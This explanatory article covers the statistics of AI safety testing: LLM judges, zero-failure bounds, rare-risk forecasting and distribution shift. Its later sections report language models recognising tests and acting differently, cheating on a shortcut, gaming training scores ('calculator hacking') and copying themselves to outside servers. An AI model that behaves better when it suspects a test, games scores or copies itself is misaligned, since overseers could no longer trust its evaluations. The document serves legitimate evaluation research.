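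Picking the best of many runs inflates a score even when nobody cheats. If ten equally safe versions each have a true rate of 95%, and the maker tests each on its own 400 questions, the best will score about 96.7% on average. The choice itself can also be unreliable. Arawjo ran eight prompts on 120 customer-support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 of those tickets at random. In 43% of the draws, the top-scoring prompt was not the best one overall. Once the maker has chosen a version, testing it on a fresh set of questions removes the inflation.

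### When a program does the judging

Doctors are expensive, so suppose the maker has a language model judge 10,000 answers instead. The true rate of unsafe answers is 5%. The judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and mistakenly flags 5% of safe ones. On average, it will flag 0.9 × 5% + 0.05 × 95%, or 9.25%, of all answers. The usual margin of error is 0.6 points, so the reported rate will look precise even though it is nearly twice the true rate.

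With t and f as before (here 90% and 5%) and r for the rate the judge reports, the true rate is

(r − f)/(t − f).

This gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85, or 5%. Epidemiologists have used the formula since 1978 to correct screening test results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and adds an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in estimating t and f from labelled examples. In simulations with an imperfect judge, the corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals from raw scores almost never did, except at a few particular rates.

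Dividing by t − f also magnifies the errors in f, and most answers are safe, so f matters a great deal. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, starts from a doctor's verdicts on a random sample of the answers and uses the judge to adjust for luck in the draw:

doctor's rate on the sample + λ(judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the sample).

If the judge flags a larger share of answers in the sample than elsewhere, the sample probably contains too many unsafe ones, and the formula lowers the estimate. The weight λ is larger for a better judge. With 300 verdicts from the doctor, the methods compare roughly as follows.

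| Method | Average estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 9.25% | 0.6 points |
| Judge corrected with t and f, from 260 safe and 40 unsafe answers | 5% | 3.1 points |
| Doctor alone, 300 random answers | 5% | 2.5 points |
| Doctor's 300 and judge's 10,000, by prediction-powered inference | 5% | 1.9 points |

Here the doctor's labels alone do better than the judge's labels corrected for its error rates. Lee and colleagues derive when that happens. At a harm rate of 5%, their condition implies that a judge equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers must be right about 96% of the time for the correction to beat the same number of human labels used alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers, was good enough, although stronger models came closer. Their correction has an advantage when the doctor's labels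 come from an earlier test with a different harm rate, because it needs only t and f to stay the same.

Many researchers check that a judge agrees well with people and then run ordinary significance tests on its raw scores, which Arawjo's simulations show is unsafe. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range usually described as "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a small bias looks like a real difference when the judge's scores are consistent, whereas noisy scores hide it. On yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but false findings could still occur about 37% of the time at an agreement of 0.81. These figures come from biases Arawjo chose to simulate, so they don't estimate how many published results are false. Tests corrected by prediction-powered inference kept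 the rate of false findings close to the intended 5%.

A demonstration on real data supports the same conclusion. Six language models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed substantially with human ratings. The models' raw scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone). The human ratings of all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the corrected analysis (p = 0.31). The correction depends on drawing the human-labelled items at random and never using them to tune the judge. Arawjo advises using at least 30 human-labelled items per system.

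Correcting for a judge's errors can still mislead if its error rates differ between the two systems being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (t − f was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen). Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 14.9 points. So if the maker measured its judge's errors on last year's assistant, the hospital should ask for new labels on this year's.

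## What a test with no failures shows about rare harms

The doctor found 20 unsafe answers among the 400 judged, but the leak test found no failures. The usual error bar is then zero, so a result with no failures needs its own calculation.

### The rule of three

The 95% upper bound is the leak rate p at which a clean test of n independent draws would have a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

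Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal JAMA. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

One hospital might accept an upper bound of 3 leaks in 10,000 conversations. But if the maker sells the assistant widely and it handles a million conversations a day, the test can't rule out 300 leaks a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the maker would need about 3 million test conversations without a leak.

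Even a good enough assistant might not get through 3 million conversations without a leak. One that leaks once in 10 million conversations, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of leaking at least once in 3 million. One leak raises the upper bound on the leak rate to 4.7/n, or about 1.6 in a million. The maker could plan from the start for a test that allows one leak, which takes about 4.7 million conversations. If its engineers repair the assistant instead, they have a new system and must restart the count.

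### A looser formula and a plan for certification

Hoeffding's inequality gives a much weaker bound from the same data. It applies to the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1. With 95% confidence, the true average is at most the observed average plus

√(ln 20 / 2n).

For 10,000 conversations with no failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.2%, about 41 times the exact bound. It is looser because it must also hold for outcomes that vary as much as coin flips, whereas rare failures vary very little. The gap widens with more testing because Hoeffding's bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the exact bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Using Hoeffding's inequality to get a bound of one in a million would require 1.5 trillion conversations with no failures.

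*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) bases a regulatory certification framework on Hoeffding's inequality. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. The developer must then show statistically that the system meets the limit, and nobody needs to inspect the model's internals. The paper's example is an emergency brake that must recognise pedestrians. For each image in a sample, the method adds random disturbances such as glare and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to those scores to estimate how often a disturbance causes a mistake. It then averages the estimates over the images and adds the margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

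Levy and Perl take their target failure probability, one in a billion, from aviation and want 99% confidence. They point out that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't calculate the number, which is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The exact zero-failure bound would need 4.6 billion trials, but that bound applies to yes-or-no outcomes, whereas the framework averages fractions.

They acknowledge that the inequality is "notoriously conservative" and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. Relying on the normal distribution is a bigger worry, because it can make a model look safer than it is. In one check on language models given text with typing errors, the method estimated 94.44% robustness and the true figure was 94.61%. That 0.17-point error is small enough for most purposes, but it is more than a million times the failure probability they hope to certify.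 Unlike the Royal Statistical Society's recommendations, the proposal requires somebody to name a tolerable rate in public.

### How far a clean test should move opinion

An upper bound doesn't tell the hospital how much its opinion of the assistant should change. Kaur approaches this by comparing two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is some fraction r of p, usually half. The likelihood ratio of a clean test is its probability under the worse rate divided by its probability under the better one:

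Λ₀ = ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ.

The new odds in favour of the worse rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ₀. Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. If the two rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, and the model refuses every prompt, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should then lower the probability of the worse one only from 50% to 44%.

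If exactly one prompt produces harm, the ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r)((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ⁻¹.

| Worse rate (the better one is half of it) | Ratio after a clean test of 520 | Ratio after one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A ratio of 1 is no evidence. For very rare harms, a clean test leaves the odds almost unchanged, while a single failure nearly doubles them. The two results are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)), which is one in 750 for 520 prompts. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean test only when p is below that rate.

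Kaur's arithmetic is correct, but the last part is easy to misread. If the worse rate is one in 100, a clean test and a single failure both favour the safer hypothesis, because a model with that rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts. The clean test outweighs a failure that points the other way only when the worse rate is between about one in 750 and one in 375.

The same formula gives the number of clean trials needed to reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were:

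n ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

Kaur derives τ from how bad an unsafe release would be compared with a needless delay. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks the release would be 100 times as bad should require τ = 0.01. That takes 915 trials without a failure for a harm rate of one in 100, and 92,097 for a rate of one in 10,000.

If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, a test with no failures cannot halve the odds that a harm occurs at a rate p rather than p/2 when p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur presents this as an impossibility theorem, and it holds under that limit, but the limit is an assumption, and a company that automates its tests may be able to run many more trials. The result also depends on the comparison rate, since distinguishing p from a rate near zero takes only half as many trials as distinguishing it from p/2.

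A better way past the limit is to use a test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose a team of expert attackers has a 90% chance of getting harmful output from an unsafe model and a 10% chance from an acceptable one. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The same reduction from ready-made prompts, at a rate of one in 1,000, would take about 4,400 clean results. A second team could report the same 90% success rate against unsafe models but also succeed against 85% of acceptable ones. Its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5, and even five independent failed campaigns would divide them by less than 8.

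These percentages are illustrations. To measure real ones, Kaur recommends trying the attackers on a model known to be unsafe. The hospital could ask the maker to build a version of the assistant with a known leak and see how often the attackers find it. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the attackers send, because they adapt each message to the last reply. The calculation will overstate the evidence if the real assistant behaves better when it recognises a test.

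### Older versions of the problem

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate, even if the software meets them. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the immediate trigger for the earlier paper was a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines running in parallel. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that such levels are very difficult to demonstrate by testing.

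Multiplying two programs' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail together only if the programs fail independently. If two separately written programs each fail once in 30,000 hours, multiplying gives roughly one joint failure in a billion hours. But the two teams may have mishandled the same difficult input, and showing that they didn't, at this level of rarity, takes about as much testing as the multiplication was supposed to save. The hospital should be equally careful about multiplying the assistant's leak rate by the share of leaks that a filter misses, if the messages that make the assistant leak also tend to make the filter miss the leak.

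In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

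A Bayesian calculation is no more encouraging. Suppose that before the test the hospital considers every leak rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean conversations, the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean conversations, the assistant therefore has about an even chance of completing another 10,000 without a leak, and about a 1% chance of completing another million. A hospital with good reasons to expect a low rate would get better odds, but those reasons would have to come from evidence other than the test.

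Language models are easier to test this way than aircraft, because a large company can afford to simulate 3 million conversations but not to fly 3 billion hours. The company would still need a judge that makes very few mistakes, and conversations that resemble real ones.

### Tasks with many steps

An assistant that works as an agent, looking up records and sending messages by itself, may take hundreds of steps to finish one job. If each step has an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance of harm in a job of 1,000 steps is

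1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

Dependence between steps can't raise the risk of the job much, because that risk never exceeds the sum of the risks of its steps, which is 10%. But dependence can lower the risk. If harmful steps come in bursts of ten, perhaps because the agent misreads a form and keeps acting on the mistake, the same rate per step gives a risk of about 1% per job.

To show by testing single steps that the risk of a 1,000-step job is no more than one in 10,000, the maker would have to show a rate per step of about one in 10 million, which takes 30 million steps without a failure. The maker might as well test whole jobs, since 30,000 jobs without a failure contain the same 30 million steps and bound the risk per job directly, with no assumption about how the risks of separate steps combine.

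Some harms happen only if every step succeeds. For example, an AI agent that copies itself to a server of its own has to pass several milestones in order. Evaluators often test each milestone separately, starting the agent from a prepared state. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what a clean record on such tests implies about a long series of attempts, which depends on how much progress a failed attempt erases.

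Suppose an agent must pass k milestones, each with chance p, and has B attempts in total, where passing or failing one milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row. Such a run could begin at roughly B points, so for small risks the chance of completing the task is about Bpᵏ. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, any k successes among the B attempts are enough, and the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!.

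Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to a record that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, the chance of passing each milestone could still be as high as 8.8%, if it is the same for all four. The record then shows that the risk of completion is at most 1% over 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but over only 10 attempts if they erase nothing. The difference grows with the number of attempts. Showing a risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts takes about 1,200 runs without a success if failures erase all progress, and 16 million if they erase nothing.

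The hospital can use this when it designs the system. Suppose a snooper has to persuade the assistant that he is a ward doctor, then get it to open a particular file, then get it to read out the diagnosis. If the assistant remembers between conversations that he is "a doctor", he can skip the first step next time. A test with no failures supports a much stronger claim if each conversation starts afresh, because he then has to complete all three steps in one conversation.

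All these figures rest on what the paper calls the transport assumption, which is that in real use the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The tests can't show whether this is true. Suppose 8.8% of snoopers have a manner that fools the assistant every time, and the rest never fool it. Tests with a new snooper for each run would show an 8.8% success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.8% chance of passing both, but the true chance is 8.8%, because the same snoopers pass both.

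### Forecasting from near misses

An assistant that refuses a question in a test might still answer it once in 10,000 tries, or once in a billion. The first rate is more worrying, but both look the same in a test that asks each question once and counts the failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each question's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. It then forecasts the highest such probability among the questions in a much larger deployment.

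The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events like record floods. Let p be the probability that a question leaks. Under conditions that often hold, −log₁₀ p for the worst question in n falls as a power of n. Suppose the worst question in 100 leaks with probability 10⁻⁵, and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in n has multiplied −log₁₀ p by 0.8, from 5 to 4. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, −log₁₀ p will be 3.2 for the worst question in 10,000 and 2.56 for the worst in 100,000, which is a leak about once in 360 tries. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest scores in the test.

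Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated questions about making dangerous substances. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes used for the worst question, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Their method's average error was still 1.7 powers of ten. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The test and deployment questions also came from the same source, and real attackers would not limit themselves to it.

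Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later found a setting where the forecast fails consistently. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. One cause of such errors is a type of prompt that is too rare to appear in the test set but will appear in a large deployment. The ten highest scores then come from the wrong prompts, so fitting the line more carefully won't correct the forecast.

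Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. With a gentler form of training on the toxic prompts, the median improvement was a factor of 3.3. Because the training suits the model to its own test, they measured the improvement on prompts they had held back, and designed the training to discourage the model from becoming predictable by becoming riskier. A buyer would still want to know whether the forecast also improved for harms that the training didn't score.

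### Making rare failures common, then correcting for it

Estimating elicitation probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always picked the most likely next word, but 74% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. The 74% figure depends heavily on the program that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the questions even if every answer were harmless.

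To save on sampling, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe version leak a record, and the unsafe version was 10,000 times more likely than the original to give each of those 100 answers. Each then counts as one ten-thousandth of a leak, so the estimate for the original is 0.01 leaks in 1,000 answers, or one in 100,000. In the experiments, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The estimate can be badly wrong if the original model has a way of leaking that the unsafe version hardly ever uses. The experiments also showed that harmless-looking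 rewording could change a question's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk of another.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) looks for ways to estimate the probability of a failure even when nobody can find an input that triggers it. Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically. Their test models were tiny, with one to four layers, and the "failure" was a particular next word with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They established the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

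One method splits the model's final internal state for each input into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the word. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling over inputs. Wu and Hilton remain interested in internal methods because an output's probability can be easy to estimate even when nobody can find an input that produces it. This would be the case if a model scrambled its input like a cryptographic hash.

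Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found faults in both approaches. For the rarest words, the search over inputs often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected for this before scoring the methods, but their correction used the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. The recombination method tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Parulekar and Liu's alternative moves towards the failure in stages and multiplies the estimated chances of getting from each stage to the next. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, it was more accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal in the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could score better because it tended to overestimate.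 A hospital worried about leaks might reasonably prefer that kind of error.

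## Carrying test results over to real use

The maker's bound of three leaks in 10,000 conversations applies only to conversations from the same source as the test conversations. If that source included no Polish conversations, an assistant that leaks in every Polish conversation and in no others would pass, whether the maker ran 10,000 test conversations or 10 million.

### How far the bound can move

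Let h(x) be the probability that the assistant leaks when it receives input x. Let P(x) be the probability of that input in the tests and Q(x) its probability in use. The two leak rates are averages of h(x), weighted by P and Q, so

rate in use − rate in tests = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))h(x).

Inputs that are more common in the tests never add to this sum, so leaving them out can't lower it. For the other inputs, h(x) is at most 1. The difference is therefore at most the sum of Q(x) − P(x) over the inputs that are more common in use. Mathematicians call that sum the total variation distance between the two sources. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have no input in common. This gives the simplest transfer inequality:

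rate in use ≤ rate in tests + total variation distance.

Suppose 99% of ward conversations come from the same source as the tests and 1% are of a kind nobody tested. The distance is 0.01, so the guaranteed bound rises from 0.03% to about 1%. At 1,000 conversations a day, the upper limit on leaks rises from about two a week to about ten a day. Another 3 million clean test conversations would barely help, because they would not include the kind that was never tested.

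The inequality allows for the worst case, in which the assistant leaks in every conversation of the new kind. If the hospital has good reason to think the assistant would leak in at most one in ten of them, the amount added falls from 1 percentage point to 0.1.

The hospital usually can't measure the distance. Before installation, it has no ward conversations to compare with the tests. Collecting some afterwards isn't enough, because people rarely write the same long message twice. Two batches of 10,000 messages from one ward would have few messages in common, so a direct comparison would put the distance near 1 even if the source hadn't changed.

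A program trained to tell test messages from real ones can show that the distance is large. If it sorts an equal mixture correctly 75% of the time, the distance is at least 2 × 0.75 − 1, or 0.5. But if it does no better than guessing, a better program might still find a difference, so this method never gives the upper limit the inequality needs.

### Correcting the mix of cases

Some differences are easy to repair. Take the 400 patient questions, of which the assistant answered 20 unsafely. Suppose 300 were about appointments, with 3 unsafe answers, and 100 were about medicines, with 17. If half the questions on the wards are about medicines, the rate to expect there is

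0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 17% = 9%,

and not the 5% in the test. Statisticians call this reweighting, since each medicine question now counts twice and each appointment question two thirds of a time. The standard error grows from 1.1 to 1.9 points because the result now depends heavily on only 100 questions.

Reweighting also works for a test with no failures. Let kind i make up a share wᵢ of real conversations, with nᵢ tests and a leak rate pᵢ. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a clean result has a probability of at least 5% only if the sum of nᵢpᵢ is at most about 3. The leak rate in use is the sum of wᵢpᵢ, so it is at most

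3 × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ.

Suppose 5% of real conversations involve someone lying about who they are.

| Clean tests with honest users | Clean tests with impostors | Upper bound on the leak rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 500 | 0.03% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 0 | about 5% |

The first row shows stratified sampling, in which the tester decides in advance how many cases of each kind to include. Here those numbers are proportional to each kind's share of real use, and the original bound still holds. In the last row there is nothing to reweight, so only the transfer inequality applies.

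Both methods need the share of each kind of case in real use, which the hospital could estimate from its message logs. They also assume that the test cases of each kind resemble the real ones. A nurse who plays an impostor for an afternoon of testing may be much less persuasive than an estranged husband with a week to prepare.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has users can draw its tests from their conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with a given fault as their forecast of how common that fault would be after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between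 August 2025 and March 2026.

For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results. They could compare replaying with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts on 13 of the kinds whose rate changed by at least half. Replaying got the direction of change right for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts for 7. But overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of what they call calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training score, and the true figure was 35.2.

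Williams and colleagues then separated two causes of error by replaying both old and new conversations through the same model. The change in users' messages explained little of the worst errors. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the live system, such as tools that responded differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, compared with 21 for calculator hacking. A hospital that replays old messages should therefore connect the assistant to a realistic copy of the record system.

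The data left out business customers and conversations with attached files, among others, so the sample covers only part of real use. Replaying conversations also doesn't show how users will adapt to the new model, and snoopers have a strong reason to adapt.

### A guarantee for the next case

Conformal prediction has the narrower aim of attaching a stated error rate to a system's output on the next case, without assuming that the system performs well. Suppose the assistant forwards patients' messages to departments and gives each department a probability of being the right one. The hospital wants a shortlist that contains the right department at least 80% of the time.

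It starts with calibration data, here nine past messages for which staff know the right department. For each message it computes a score, 1 minus the probability the assistant gave to the right department, so a high score means a bad prediction. In order, the scores are

0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.40, 0.58, 0.75, 0.88.

With N calibration scores and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.75. For a new message, the hospital lists every department whose score is at most 0.75, which means the assistant gave it a probability of at least 0.25. If the assistant gives cardiology 0.55, the pharmacy 0.30 and billing 0.15, the shortlist is cardiology and the pharmacy.

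The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Under this assumption, the new message's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, ties aside. The right department is on the list exactly when that score falls in the first eight places, which has probability 8/10. If the permitted error rate were 5%, the rule would require the tenth of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the list would have to include every department.

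The guarantee doesn't depend on the model being right, but it doesn't ensure short lists either, according to *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026). If the assistant is poor, the lists will be long and useless. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) explains that removing cases from the calibration data because the model got them wrong breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. Distribution shift also breaks exchangeability. Conformal prediction therefore can't carry a result from the maker's tests to the wards, and the hospital has to calibrate on ward messages.

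The 80% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new messages. If messages are drawn independently, about one in twenty thresholds set from nine calibration messages would cover fewer than 57% of future messages. With 999 calibration messages, coverage would nearly always be between 76% and 84%.

The 80% is also an average over kinds of patient. If nine patients in ten write in English, the list could contain the right department for 85% of them and only 35% of the others, and still reach 80% overall. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) shows this problem when the method is applied to the factual accuracy of chatbots' answers. With one threshold calibrated on questions about inventions and landmarks together, the standard method reached its target over the two topics combined but not within each,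 while a version that adapts to the question came close in both.

The hospital could calibrate separately for each language if it had enough messages in each, but it couldn't do the same for each patient. According to *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026), no method can give an exact guarantee for every input from a finite sample without strong extra assumptions.

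### Two rules that pass the same tests

A system sometimes fails on new inputs because it learned the wrong goal. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right as skilfully as before. It had learned to move right rather than to get the coin. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its abilities under distribution shift but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

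As Levine points out, held-back test data from the same source can't distinguish the two rules, because both score perfectly. The hospital assistant could have a similar fault if, in its training examples, everyone entitled to a record wrote in ward abbreviations and nobody else did. It might then have learned to respond to the abbreviations instead of whether the user was entitled to the record. If 1% of test conversations broke the pattern, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did, but if none broke it, no sample would be large enough. The hard part is thinking of the second rule, because a tester who has done that needs only a minute to write a case that separates the two.

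Predicting which rule training will produce would help, and Levine poses this as an open problem for a simplified version of the game. The world is a line, and a small two-layer network learns to imitate perfect play. The coin is in a random place in a fraction ε of the training games and at the right-hand end in the rest. The task is to calculate the probability, over the random starting values of the parameters, that the trained network goes right when the coin is on the left.

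For linear networks, the simplest kind, mathematicians know that the starting values don't matter and that the way the position is written as numbers determines the outcome. Under some technical conditions, the same holds for standard idealised networks of infinite width. For real networks, the problem is open for every ε, even when the hidden layer has only two units, so the theory is still far from predicting what a language model with billions of parameters learned about patient records.

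### Models that recognise a test

Everything so far assumes that the assistant treats the same message the same way in a test and on the wards, but an assistant that can tell the two apart may not. Suppose it recognises 80% of the maker's 10,000 test conversations as tests and never leaks in those, whatever it would do on the wards. Only the other 2,000 then carry any information, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.15%, provided that recognition is unrelated to how likely a request is to cause a leak. The maker doesn't know how many of the tests the assistant recognises, and if it recognises them all, there is no bound.

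Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from both and measured how often each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of three companies did best in its family.

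These figures also give a lower limit on the total variation distance. If A is the measured share, the distance is at least

1 − √(2(1 − A)),

which is 0.53 when A is 0.89. For these two collections, then, the transfer inequality can't guarantee a harm rate in use below 53%. Part of that distance is innocent, since the real transcripts contained a larger share of coding work.

Models mention being tested much less often when they aren't asked about it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that, for 11 of 15 models, less than 5% of the written reasoning treated the task as a test in every condition. Other tests have found much higher rates. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also warn that a model may recognise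 a test without mentioning it in writing.

The bound depends on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the results conflict. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its scores substantially, with the correct purpose and an incorrect one moving them in opposite directions.

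*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test in one environment that offered a tempting shortcut. When the author added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

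Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, expects the problem to get much worse. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* he argues that developers are losing the ability to observe how models behave when they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. He writes that training gives models goals nobody intended, which they often go to extremes to achieve. He expects a capable model to read the safety protocols, recognise when a temptation is staged, and behave well. Developers will also optimise whatever measures of alignment they invent, so scores will rise whether or not the models are aligned. He concludes that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", and that today's models may be the last whose good behaviour is trustworthy evidence.

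If a trustworthy model passes a staged test 99% of the time and an untrustworthy model that recognises the test as staged passes 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a pass is about 0.96. A pass therefore barely lowers the odds that the model is untrustworthy, whereas a failure multiplies them by five. Such tests can still provide useful evidence against a model even when a pass is almost no evidence in its favour.

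*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), citing an Anthropic document from the same year, reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said in a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, that safety evaluations were giving a much weaker signal than before.

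There are two good reasons not to accept Selsam's conclusion in full generality. First, recognising a test and acting on that recognition are different abilities. The OpenAI comparison found that models looked worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what he predicts. This is somewhat reassuring about those six models, but it also means that a hospital can't correct for recognition by adding a safety margin, because it doesn't know the direction of the error. Second, developers can make tests that are hard to recognise. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, models identified the replays as tests about as rarely as they misidentified live traffic.

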